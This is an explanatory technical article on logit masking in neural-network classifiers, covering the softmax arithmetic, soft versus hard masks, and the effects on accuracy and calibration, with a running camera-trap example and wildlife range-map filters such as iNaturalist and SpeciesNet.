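# Masking logits to enforce hard rules on neural network outputs

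## What does it mean to mask a forbidden output?

Logit masking enforces a rule on a neural network's outputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by fitting the function to examples. A network that sorts inputs into categories computes a score, called a logit, for each category and then turns the scores into probabilities. Masking a category means replacing its score with minus infinity just before the scores are turned into probabilities. The category's probability is then exactly zero, whatever the network learned and whatever the input. Chess programs use masking to rule out illegal moves, and language models use it to keep generated text within a required format.

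Ecologists photograph wildlife with motion-triggered cameras, or camera traps. According to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026), the larger projects now collect thousands or even millions of pictures, which would take people decades to identify by hand. Suppose a network sorts the cat pictures from one such camera in Kenya under four labels: leopard, serval, caracal and jaguar. Leopards and jaguars look much alike, and the network sometimes confuses them. But jaguars live only in the Americas, so anyone who knows where the camera is can rule out the jaguar label before looking at the picture.

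### Scores, probabilities and loss

A network of this kind is a classifier: it maps an input x, here a picture, to one of a fixed list of outputs y, here the four labels. Its last layer produces one real number for each label, and this unnormalised score is the logit. A logit means nothing by itself, since adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

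p(y | x) = exp(z(y)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

Here z(y) is the logit of label y, and the sum runs over all labels k. Suppose that for one picture the logits for leopard, serval, caracal and jaguar are 2, 1, 0 and 3. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 20.09, which add up to 31.19. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 and 0.644, so the classifier's answer is jaguar. Leopard's logit is one higher than serval's, so leopard is e (about 2.72) times as probable as serval.

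Engineers train such a classifier by comparing its probabilities with the correct labels. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. If the animal in the picture is a leopard, the loss is −ln 0.237, or 1.44. If the network had given leopard a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over the examples.

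### The rule and the mask

In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) define a rule as a function C that maps each input x to a non-empty set C(x) of allowed outputs. For the Kenyan camera, C(x) contains leopard, serval and caracal. The rule must be known, so that a program can work out C(x) for any input without using the network. Wang and colleagues explicitly allow the rule to be wrong in some cases, as it would be for a jaguar that had escaped from a Nairobi zoo, whose correct label is outside C(x).

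The mask is a vector m with one entry per label, 0 if the label is allowed and minus infinity if it is forbidden. The program adds it to the logits and then applies the softmax as before:

p_C(y | x) = exp(z(y) + m(y)) / Σₖ exp(z(k) + m(k))

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden label has a numerator of zero and adds nothing to the sum in the denominator. Here is the arithmetic for the picture above:

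| Label | Logit | Base probability | Mask | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 2 | 0.237 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Serval | 1 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Caracal | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Jaguar | 3 | 0.644 | −∞ | 0 |

The network before this step is the base model, and the network with the step added is the masked model. The step changes nothing inside the network. Setting jaguar's logit to zero instead of minus infinity would not remove jaguar, because exp(0) is 1 and jaguar would keep a probability of 0.083, the same as caracal. C(x) must be non-empty because if the rule forbade every label, the formula would divide zero by zero.

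Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation*, use this formula for a fleet of delivery drones. At each decision, a network scores the open tasks, and any task that would exceed the drone's maximum range or miss its deadline gets a score of minus infinity. New orders arrive while the drones are in the air, so the allowed tasks change between decisions, and the program builds a new mask each time.

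One could get the same probabilities by applying the softmax to the allowed labels alone. Konstantinov and Utkin (2024), in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, accordingly call the mask redundant, since the network computes scores that the mask then throws away, and for most purposes they prefer a network with outputs only for the admissible cases. They grant the mask one advantage, which is flexibility when the choice of rule depends on the input. The camera software is such a case. Move the camera to Brazil, add the rule that the other three cats do not live there, and the same network works with a different mask. (It also becomes useless, in an instructive way. With only jaguar left, the masked model gives jaguar a probability of 1 for every picture, including a picture of a tapir.)

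### Masking is conditioning

The masked probabilities have a simple relation to the base ones. Call the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed outputs the allowed mass, and write it Z. Here it is 0.237 + 0.087 + 0.032, or 0.356. The masked softmax has the same numerators as the ordinary one for allowed labels, and its denominator is smaller by the factor Z. Hence

p_C(y | x) = p(y | x) / Z for allowed y, and 0 for forbidden y.

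This is the formula for the conditional probability of y given that the answer lies in C(x). Konstantinov and Utkin derive it from the definition of conditional probability. Since the rule is either true or false for each output, they get a vector of zeros and ones, which multiplies the network's probabilities before renormalisation.

Masking divides the probability of every allowed label by the same number, so the ratios among them don't change. Leopard was 2.72 times as probable as serval before masking and is still 2.72 times as probable afterwards. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with text. Suppose a language model assigns 100 times as much probability to the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to the same sentence with Africa. If both sentences satisfy the constraint, conditioning on it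 leaves the factor at 100. The order of the allowed labels also stays the same, so the masked model's first choice is always the allowed label that the base model ranked highest. Masking changes the first choice only where the base model ranked a forbidden label first.

Several rules can be combined by adding their masks. The sum of two masks is minus infinity for any label that either rule forbids, so it enforces both rules, and the order of addition does not matter. The one danger is that two rules that each allow some labels may together forbid all of them.

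Masking conditions only on "the answer is not jaguar", which is less information than knowing the picture came from Kenya. The location also tells us how common each cat is there. If servals far outnumber caracals around the camera, the probability of serval should rise relative to caracal. The mask doesn't make this adjustment. It keeps the other three cats in the same proportions the base model gave them, based on the picture and its training data.

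### The nearest distribution that obeys the rule

There are many ways to obey the rule. One could hand jaguar's 0.644 to leopard, the runner-up, or share it equally among the three African cats. Dividing by Z has a particular claim to be the right choice: among all distributions that obey the rule, it is the one that departs least from the base model. To make this precise one needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions q and p it is

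KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over the outputs and an output with q(y) = 0 contributes nothing. The quantity is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable q makes them than p does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Now let q be any distribution that obeys the rule, so that all its probability lies on allowed outputs. On those outputs the base probability p(y) equals Z times the masked probability p_C(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

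KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (Z · p_C(y)) ) = KL(q ‖ p_C) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every q. The other term is never negative and is zero only when q is the masked distribution. So the masked distribution is the unique minimiser, and its distance from the base model is −log Z, which for the picture is −ln 0.356, or 1.03 nats. Kim and colleagues prove this for whole texts and call the masked distribution the I-projection of the model onto the set of distributions that obey the rule. The same argument applies to labels.

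Other ways of ruling out jaguar land farther from the original distribution than masking does. Giving all of jaguar's probability to leopard yields 0.881, 0.087 and 0.032, at a distance of 1.16 nats. Splitting it equally among the three remaining cats gives a distance of 1.17 nats, and giving leopard a probability of 1 gives 1.44. The margins are small in this example, but for any logits and any rule, the masked distribution is the closest to the original that the rule allows.

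The distance also measures how much probability the base model put on forbidden outputs for a given input. Masking moves the distribution by 0.01 nats when the allowed mass is 0.99 and by 4.6 nats when it is 0.01.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the theorem holds only for the direction written above. In the reverse direction, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite for every distribution q that obeys the rule, because p gives jaguar a positive probability and q gives it none, so it cannot be used to rank the candidates. The theorem also concerns closeness to the base model, not to the truth. If the base model cannot distinguish a serval from a caracal, the masked model cannot either.

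### Soft masks

A milder version of the operation subtracts a finite penalty μ from the forbidden logits and leaves the allowed ones alone. This is the soft mask, and Wang and colleagues treat it together with the hard mask in a single formula,

z_μ(y) = z(y) − μ · v(y)

where v(y) is 1 if the rule forbids y and 0 if it allows it. At μ = 0 this is the base model, and at μ = ∞ it is the masked model. In between, the odds of a forbidden answer against an allowed one shrink by the factor exp(−μ). Written out, the total probability left on forbidden outputs is

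(1 − Z) exp(−μ) / ( Z + (1 − Z) exp(−μ) )

and this goes to zero as μ grows. Ratios among the allowed labels are the same at every setting. For the picture from Kenya:

| Penalty μ | Jaguar | Leopard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.534 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.665 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.665 |

The penalty needed depends on the input, even though the difference from the hard mask looks negligible by μ = 10 for this picture. Pushing the probability of jaguar below one in a million takes a μ of about 14.4 for this picture, and about 20.7 for one on which the base model gave jaguar 0.999. The hard mask guarantees a given bound for every input, but no finite penalty does, because nothing in the softmax caps a logit.

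In exchange, the soft mask can still give the right output when the rule is wrong. With μ = 5, jaguar is still the top label if its logit exceeds the highest allowed logit by more than 5, so a clear image of the escaped zoo animal could be labelled correctly. The same substitution as in the projection result shows that the soft-masked distribution is the q that minimises KL(q ‖ p) plus μ times the probability that q gives to forbidden outputs. So μ is a penalty, in nats, for breaking the rule, and the hard mask is the limit where that penalty is infinite.

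### Deleting, drawing again, and training

Masking a label redistributes its probability among the remaining labels. People new to masking often confuse it with filtering the finished answer, which can give very different results. Suppose a program takes the classifier's top label and discards it if the rule forbids it. The top label for the Kenyan picture is jaguar, so the picture ends up with no label, even though the second-ranked label, leopard, is allowed. A slightly better program sets jaguar's probability to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so they add up to only 0.356. If the software reports a species only when its probability exceeds one half, leopard fails at 0.237, but it passes with the masked model's 0.665. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum gives exactly the masked softmax, so it makes no mathematical difference whether the redistribution happens before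 the softmax or after it.

Google's wildlife classifier *SpeciesNet* replaces a forbidden species with a broader group. Its more than 2,000 labels include groups such as the cat family, Felidae, alongside single species. A user may supply a country code, and if the most likely species is on the disallowed list for that country, the software "rolls up" the prediction to a higher group that the list permits. The raw scores in the output file remain unfiltered and may still show a species that does not occur in that country. For the picture from Kenya, such a system would probably return something like "cat family", whereas a masked model returns "leopard, 0.665". According to the documentation, the designers would rather return a broad label with confidence than risk a wrong species. Masking instead relies on the base model's evidence about the remaining cats being good enough to use once jaguar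 is ruled out.

If the program draws its answer at random from the probabilities, as game-playing and text-generating systems often do, it can also enforce the rule by sampling repeatedly until it draws an allowed output. Kim and colleagues show that this procedure yields exactly the conditional distribution. *Optimised Playout Implementations for the Ludii General Game System* (2021) applies the same idea to simulated games, where the software detects an illegal move only after sampling it. Rejecting the move and renormalising preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining moves. Redrawing can be slow, because each draw succeeds with probability Z. The expected number of draws is therefore 1/Z, about 2.8 for the camera picture and a thousand for an input with an allowed mass of 0.001. A mask needs one pass in either case, provided the program can list the forbidden outputs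 in advance.

Penalty training instead adds a term to the training loss that grows with the violation, which is the probability that the network gives to forbidden outputs (0.644 in the example). It does not change the prediction step. The network learns to break the rule less often, but it cannot learn never to break it, because a softmax over finite logits gives every output a positive probability. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that no amount of fine-tuning fully eliminates any sequence that the original language model could produce.

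### Where the technique came from

Language processing systems assigned infinite cost to forbidden outputs well before the current generation of neural networks. In 2004, Roth and Yih's *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* described a way to label the people, places and organisations in a sentence together with the relations between them, such as who killed whom. Roth and Yih trained separate classifiers for entities and relations, without constraints on how the labels had to fit together, and converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax. At prediction time, each label had a cost equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, and any combination that broke a constraint, such as a killing whose victim was a place, had infinite cost. (The actual program used a very large number instead of infinity.) An optimiser then searched for the combination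 with the lowest cost.

Minimising that total is the same as finding the most probable allowed combination, so this is the hard mask expressed as costs, except that it returns one best answer and doesn't need to renormalise. Roth and Yih tested it on 1,437 sentences from news articles. Among the relations that each system labelled correctly, they counted how often the labels of the two entities were wrong. This happened in 5 to 25 percent of cases without the constraints and never with them, as the method guarantees.

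Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Learning and Inference with Constraints*, turned the approach into a general framework, the constrained conditional model. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012) gave a fuller account in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*. They score an output by taking the ordinary model's score and subtracting a penalty for each constraint, multiplied by how far the output violates that constraint. A finite penalty makes a constraint soft and an infinite one makes it hard, which is where the formula with μ comes from. They also stress that one can apply constraints to a model somebody else has already trained, without retraining it, which accounts for much of the method's appeal since.

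Masking also comes from game-playing programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, whose network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move. Such a network has a fixed list of moves, but the legal ones change every turn, so programs of this type exponentiate the scores, set the entries for illegal moves to zero and divide the rest by their sum. The chess model in *Matilda* (2026) assigns probabilities to a vocabulary of 4,352 moves. On real positions, the probabilities sum to one and every illegal move gets exactly zero.

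*Deep Adaptive Semantic Logic (DASL)* (Sikka, Silberfarb and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that compiles statements of formal logic into a neural network and uses masks that depend on logical conditions. In one task, the system chooses among 70 possible relationships between two objects in a photograph. A rule states that "riding" applies only if the first object can ride and the second can be ridden. When this condition fails, the logic lowers the score for "riding" to a large negative constant. Because the constant is finite, this is, strictly speaking, closer to a very strong soft mask than to a hard one. The program checks the condition outside the classifier, using the object labels already in the data and a fixed list that records, for example, whether a person can ride and whether a horse can be ridden.

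## When does masking make predictions more accurate?

Masking changes a classifier's top-ranked label only when the rule forbids that label. Whether the change helps depends on how often the rule is right, how well the base model ranks the remaining labels, and how accuracy is measured. Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the top-ranked label is the true one. Log loss (also called cross-entropy loss) depends on how much probability the true label received. The same mask can improve top-1 accuracy and make log loss much worse.

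### Top-1 accuracy

Suppose first that the rule is never wrong, so the true label is always in C(x). Masking then cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, for any input or network. It removes only forbidden labels and keeps the rest in order, so a true label ranked first stays first. At worst, it replaces one wrong label with another. The guarantee also holds for top-5 accuracy, because masking may remove labels ranked above the true one but cannot move new ones ahead of it.

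Now let the rule be fallible. Where the base model's top label is allowed, the base and masked models give the same answer. Any difference comes from inputs with a forbidden top label. On those, the masked model is right if the best allowed label is the true one, and the base model is right if the forbidden label is. Hence

change in accuracy = P(top label forbidden, best allowed label true) − P(top label forbidden and true)

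where P is the share of inputs. Suppose the Kenyan camera takes 1,000 pictures of cats and the base model's answer is jaguar for 80 of them. Of these, 77 show African cats, and for 60 of the 77 the best allowed label is correct. The other three show the jaguar that escaped from the Nairobi zoo. Masking corrects 60 answers and spoils three, so accuracy rises by 5.7 percentage points. The remaining 17 are wrong either way. If the jaguar also walked through two pictures that the base model labelled leopard, those make no difference, since both models get them wrong.

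The accuracy lost to a bad rule therefore cannot exceed the rule's error rate, and it is usually smaller, because masking can only spoil answers that the base model had right. If a classifier never recognises jaguars, a rule that forbids them cannot lower its accuracy. As a classifier improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the rule to correct, and more of its forbidden answers are right. A rule that helped an earlier network may therefore hurt a better one, even if the wildlife in Kenya has not changed.

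A soft mask keeps the forbidden answers in which the base model is most confident. This makes it more accurate than a hard mask if those answers are right more often than the allowed answers that would replace them. If the rule is perfect, every forbidden answer is wrong, so a larger penalty μ never lowers accuracy.

### Log loss

For a single input with allowed mass Z and true label y, a soft mask lowers the log loss by

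−ln( Z + (1 − Z) exp(−μ) ) − μ · v(y)

where v(y) is 1 if the rule forbids the true label and 0 otherwise. The logarithm comes from the softmax denominator, which shrinks when the forbidden labels lose weight. It is never a cost, and it is larger the more probability the base model had put on forbidden labels. The other part is a charge of μ nats for every input on which the rule is wrong. Averaged over all inputs, the charge is μr, where r is the rule error rate.

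Theorem 4.3 of Wang and colleagues shows that some soft mask lowers the average log loss if and only if V > r, where V is the base model's average violation. The proof differentiates the expression above with respect to μ. The slope of the average gain is the average probability that the soft-masked model still puts on forbidden outputs, minus r. At μ = 0 that probability is V, and it falls steadily towards zero as μ grows. The gain therefore rises at first, peaks and then declines if V is above r, and declines from the start otherwise.

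The best soft mask leaves forbidden outputs with an average probability of r, the frequency with which they turn out to be true. If one picture in a hundred shows a jaguar and the base model already gives jaguar an average probability of 0.01, no penalty on jaguar will improve the log loss.

You can measure V on unlabelled pictures, because it depends only on the network's outputs and the rule. Estimating r requires labelled pictures, and finding no exceptions among them doesn't prove that r is zero. If r were 0.6 percent, a sample of 500 independent pictures would still contain no exceptions about one time in twenty.

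### Choosing the penalty

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gain. The probability that a soft mask leaves on forbidden outputs is (1 − Z) exp(−μ) over a divisor of at most 1, so its average is at least V exp(−μ). The gain therefore grows at a rate of at least V exp(−μ) − r. Integrating from zero to μ gives

average gain ≥ V (1 − exp(−μ)) − μr

The right-hand side is largest at μ = ln(V/r). If the base model has a violation of V = 0.10 and the rule is wrong in 2 percent of cases (r = 0.02), the best penalty by this bound is ln 5, or about 1.61, which divides the odds of a forbidden answer by five. The guaranteed gain is then 0.10 × 0.8 − 1.61 × 0.02, or about 0.048 nats per picture.

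Their Corollary 4.5 gives the upper limit on μ for the guarantee to hold. The bound returns to zero at this limit, μ = η + W(−η exp(−η)), where η is the ratio V/r and W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w). The values below are for r fixed at 0.02.

| Violation V | Best μ by the bound | Guaranteed gain (nats) | Largest μ guaranteed not to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.87 |
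| 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.006 | 1.59 |
| 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.048 | 4.97 |
| 0.20 | 2.30 | 0.134 | 10.00 |

The bound uses only the average violation, but the true gain also depends heavily on how the violation is spread across pictures. If the base model gives jaguar a probability of 0.10 on every picture, the best μ is 1.69 and the gain is 0.051 nats, so the bound is nearly tight. If it gives jaguar 0.991 on one picture in ten and 0.001 on the rest, V is still 0.10, but the best μ is about 6.1 and the gain is 0.33 nats. The value ln(V/r) is never larger than the best μ, but it can be much smaller. With enough labelled pictures, it is better to try a range of penalties and keep the one with the lowest log loss. This search is easy because the gain has a single peak.

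With r = 0.02, a hard mask has an infinite average log loss, because it gives the true label a probability of zero in 2 percent of cases and −ln 0 is infinite. The average would still be infinite if this happened in only one picture in a million, such as a picture of an escaped jaguar.

If the rule is perfect, the penalty disappears and the gain keeps growing with μ, so the hard mask is the best choice. Its gain is then exactly the average of −ln Z, which is the third part of the theorem, because masking divides the true label's probability by Z. For the picture where the base model gave leopard a probability of 0.237, masking lowers the log loss from 1.44 to 0.41 nats, and the difference of 1.03 is −ln 0.356. Since −ln Z also measures how far masking moves the distribution, the loss falls by the same amount as the distribution moves when the rule is right.

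### Why the two measures can disagree

Top-1 accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, so a mask changes it only when a forbidden label was on top, and each exception to the rule adds at most one wrong answer. Log loss changes whenever the mask moves any probability, and a single exception can increase it without limit. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the hard mask raised accuracy by 5.7 points but made the log loss infinite.

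Masking can also lower accuracy while improving log loss. Suppose that two pictures in a hundred show the escaped jaguar, and that on both the base model gives jaguar a probability of 0.5 and leopard 0.4. On the other 98 it gives jaguar 0.1 and ranks the correct cat first. A soft mask with μ = ln 5 makes the model label both jaguars as leopards, so accuracy drops from 100 to 98 percent. The average log loss still improves by 0.06 nats, because the mask slightly raises the probability of the correct label on each of the other 98 pictures.

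Wang and colleagues also analyse a measure between these two, one minus the probability of the true label. This is the error rate of a program that samples its answer from the model. They prove that some soft mask lowers this error if the violation exceeds the rule's failures when each input is weighted by the probability the base model gave to its true label. Exceptions to the rule that the base model would have missed anyway count for little, much as in top-1 accuracy. A hard mask also remains viable, because no single mistake can add more than 1 to the total error.

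The measure of accuracy should depend on how the predictions will be used. An ecologist who files each picture under one species cares about the top label, and can accept a hard mask that is occasionally wrong. Someone who feeds the probabilities into a statistical model of where servals live needs a mask that never sets a probability to zero when it should be small but positive.

### Range maps as masks

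Wildlife classifiers are a good test of whether masking improves accuracy, because they use location rules that people know to be imperfect. *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2019) describes two ways to add location without retraining the classifier. A program can weight each species by how common it is at the location, which amounts to a soft mask with a different penalty for each species. It can also apply a hard mask that allows only the species people have observed there, for instance in a certain city or zoo.

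Dorm, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Binary Species Range Maps*, compared hard and soft masking on 282,974 pictures of 39,444 species. The pictures came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of wild plants and animals, and each had the coordinates where it was taken. A separate network, trained on 35.5 million iNaturalist observations, predicted how likely each species was to occur at any point on Earth. The researchers tried several ways of setting a threshold to turn these predictions into a map with a yes or no at each location. They then gave the image classifier's score for a species a weight of zero wherever the map excluded that species. The soft version replaced the zero with a small constant, such as 0.01. A weight of 0.01 corresponds to a logit penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6.

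The image classifier alone got 75.4 percent of the pictures right. With the maps, top-1 accuracy in percent was:

| How the map sets its threshold | Hard mask | Softened mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every species | 52.7 | 75.7 |
| 0.1 for every species | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| 0.01 for every species | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Lowest score at any recorded sighting of the species | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| 5th percentile of the scores at recorded sightings | 80.0 | 81.8 |

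A threshold of 0.5 is far too strict, because the network's scores are low for most species nearly everywhere. By the identity for top-1 accuracy, a net loss of 22.7 points means that the map excluded the true species in at least 22.7 percent of the pictures that the classifier had been given, counting only pictures it had labelled correctly. Softening the same map brings accuracy back to about where it started, probably because the map penalises nearly every species in nearly every place, and subtracting the same number from all the logits does not change the predictions.

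The last two rows of the table show that the best map depends on the kind of mask. Setting the threshold at the lowest score of any recorded sighting gives a generous map, which includes every place in the training data where someone saw the species. A single vagrant, an animal that has strayed far outside its normal range, can therefore stretch the map across a continent. Dorm and colleagues proposed using the 5th percentile instead, which ignores the lowest-scoring twentieth of the sightings. This gives much better maps by their main test, agreement with range maps drawn by experts. Compared with the generous map, it makes a slightly worse hard mask (80.0 against 80.4 percent) but a better soft one (81.8 against 80.8). A hard mask completely rules out any species it wrongly excludes, so it works better with a map that errs on the generous side.

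Accuracy and log loss also give opposite results for the 5th-percentile map. Its hard mask raises accuracy by 4.6 points, but the map is built to forbid the true species at about one training sighting in twenty. If the test pictures are at all similar, the mask's log loss is infinite.

Using the predicted scores directly as weights, without a threshold, gave 81.6 percent. Cole, Van Horn and colleagues had tested many such weightings on the same pictures in *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023). Their best model raised accuracy by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for a simple grid of past observations. Weights from logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model that produced very poor maps, lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points. A soft mask limits the damage from any one wrong exclusion, but it offers little protection against a map that is wrong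 almost everywhere.

Better maps did not reliably make better filters either. Across 12 of their networks, Cole and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between agreement with one global set of expert maps and the improvement in image classification. A map can help a classifier without being accurate everywhere, because it only has to separate species that look alike. For example, a jaguar map that misplaces the edge of the range by 300 kilometres in Brazil can still rule out jaguars in a photo taken in Kenya.

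These gains probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. The maps and the test pictures both come from iNaturalist users, who are concentrated in Europe and North America and in places that are easy to reach. For a camera in a remote forest, the map is based on fewer sightings, so the rule error rate is probably higher.

### Filters in everyday use

iNaturalist combines both kinds of mask. iNaturalist weights its computer-vision suggestions by an unthresholded map, and reports that this improved top-1 suggestions by about 4 percent over its earlier method, a grid of one-degree squares. On top of the weights there is a filter. According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the site by default displays only species that look similar and that the map places nearby. If no similar-looking species passes, it shows the similar-looking ones from anywhere.

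This fallback handles an empty list, but it can't help when the list includes a wrong species and omits the right one. A user describes such a case in *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, a post on the iNaturalist forum. Sequoia National Park in California has many recorded observations of the shrub *Malacothamnus fremontii* and none of its relative *Malacothamnus orbiculatus*, yet the site suggested *M. orbiculatus* and left out *M. fremontii*. The user traced the problem to a single map hexagon, which excluded *M. fremontii* despite several observations inside it. In terms of the accuracy identity, the mask may well have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Errors in a range map repeat at the same location, so this one affects every visitor to that part of the park.

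Some filters use much cruder rules. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a plant classifier for south-western Europe that removes about 3,000 of its 7,806 classes. The rule averages the coordinates of each species' training pictures and drops the species if that point lies outside France, Spain, Italy and Switzerland. This correctly removes a plant that grows only in Japan. But a plant common in both Spain and Canada could have its average point in the Atlantic, and the classifier would then be unable to predict it even for pictures taken in Spain. Similarly, in code generation, a mask built from a partial grammar blocks valid programs.

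SpeciesNet, the camera-trap classifier, takes a more cautious approach. Google warns that without a country code the software may, for example, predict a kangaroo for a picture from England. With the code, it replaces such a label with a broader group. If only exact species count as correct, this filter can never correct a wrong answer, and it can remove a correct one if the country list is wrong. But it can make the remaining species names more reliable. Birch and Morris report that SpeciesNet names a species 83 percent of the time and that 94.5 percent of those names are correct. Multiplying the two gives about 78 percent correct species overall. Changing a false kangaroo label to "mammal" lowers the first figure, raises the second and leaves the overall 78 percent unchanged.

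Many errors can remain after a location filter is applied. In an independent test, Fergus (2026), *Standing on Open Shoulders*, ran SpeciesNet with the country set to the United Kingdom on 20,212 hand-checked pictures, some of them empty. It gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, in 59.0 percent of them. A classifier that Fergus had trained further on British wildlife, with only 28 labels, reached 88.8 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the two systems had different training pictures and SpeciesNet loses marks whenever it answers with a broader group. But many of the distinctions that matter in Britain are between animals that both live there, such as red and grey squirrels, or roe and fallow deer. A country filter allows both species in each pair, so it can't correct a mix-up between them. Further training can, and when Fergus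 repeated it from a newer base network, the number of roe deer mislabelled as fallow fell by 69 percent.

BirdNET, a program that identifies birds from sound recordings, has a range filter that also uses the week of the year, so a migratory bird can be allowed in May and forbidden in December. The developers built one version from volunteer birdwatchers' checklists. BirdNET's *Creating Your Own Species List* warns that large parts of Africa and Asia are underrepresented in these data. The documentation of a newer model describes its predictions as intentionally coarse. The developers advise researchers who know their study area to write their own list, saying that an expert's list will always do better.

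An expert's species list probably has fewer errors than an automatic one, but it does not always make predictions more accurate. It is still a hard mask, and the species it wrongly excludes are the ones nobody expected. In a survey meant to detect new arrivals, those may be the most important species. The masked output contains no trace of a forbidden label, so someone has to check the base model's scores, which SpeciesNet keeps in its output file for the top five labels, and look for pictures where a forbidden species, such as an escaped jaguar, came first by a wide margin.

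## What does masking do to calibration?

With jaguar masked, the camera software reports "leopard, 0.665" for the Kenyan picture. An ecologist who estimates leopard numbers from thousands of such reports needs about two in three of them to be right. Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure this because it ignores the stated probabilities. Log loss depends on it, but also on other qualities of the classifier.

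### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 70 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Full calibration requires this for every label. Experiments usually test top-label calibration, which considers only the most probable label and its probability, called the confidence.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

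ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ of the N predictions fall in bin m. Suppose a classifier gets 80 percent of 600 pictures right with an average confidence of 0.9, and 60 percent of another 400 right with an average confidence of 0.6. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), binned estimates are also biased and may not approach the true error even with unlimited data. A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful. If 40 percent of a camera's cat pictures show leopards, a program that answers "leopard, 0.4" to every one has an ECE of zero.

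A proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Log loss is proper, and so is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true label, 0 for the others). A loss of one minus the probability of the true label is not proper. If the animal is a leopard 70 percent of the time, a program that gives "leopard" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.42 by that measure, while one that gives it a probability of 1 averages 0.3. Proper scores penalise bad calibration, but they also reward a classifier for telling pictures apart, so a score can improve while calibration gets worse.

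### What the extra confidence rests on

Dividing by the allowed mass Z raised the probability of leopard from 0.237 to 0.665, and raised the probabilities of the other African cats by the same factor of 2.81. All of the added confidence comes from the rule, since masking added no evidence from the image.

Whether 0.665 is the right probability for leopard depends only on the proportions of the three African cats among pictures like this one. Suppose 1,000 Kenyan pictures produce these same four logits. If 665 show leopards, 245 servals and 90 caracals, the masked model is perfectly calibrated on them, even though the base model's probabilities were wrong for all four labels. The base model favoured jaguar, which shrank the probabilities of the allowed labels by a common factor, and dividing by Z cancels any error of that kind. If the counts are instead 400, 350 and 250, the masked model is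 overconfident by 26.5 percentage points. Masking still improves ECE in that case, because the base model answered "jaguar" with a confidence of 0.644 and was never right.

Masking can worsen calibration when the base model's top label was already allowed. Suppose the base model gives leopard 0.5, jaguar 0.4, serval 0.07 and caracal 0.03, and half of such pictures do show leopards, so its top label is perfectly calibrated. Masking out jaguar leaves the answer and its accuracy unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.83. In general, masking changes the confidence in an allowed top label from c to c/Z, where Z is the total probability the base model gives to allowed labels. The new confidence is closer to the actual accuracy only if that accuracy is above the midpoint between c and c/Z, so masking helps only a classifier that was underconfident enough on such pictures.

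Log loss still improves in this example, by 0.51 nats on every picture, as it always does when the rule is right. The Brier score can get worse even when the rule is right. On a picture of a serval, it worsens from 1.28 to 1.48 because the mask adds far more probability to leopard than to serval.

The smaller the allowed mass, the more the result depends on tiny probabilities. Suppose the base model is nearly certain of a jaguar:

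| Label | Base | Masked | Base, slightly different picture | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Leopard | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Serval | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Caracal | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A shift of 0.003, too small to notice in the base model's output, has changed the masked answer from leopard to serval. One reason to distrust the ratios between such small probabilities is that the cross-entropy loss for a training picture of a jaguar depends only on the probability of jaguar. How the network divides the last 0.01 among the other cats doesn't affect the loss.

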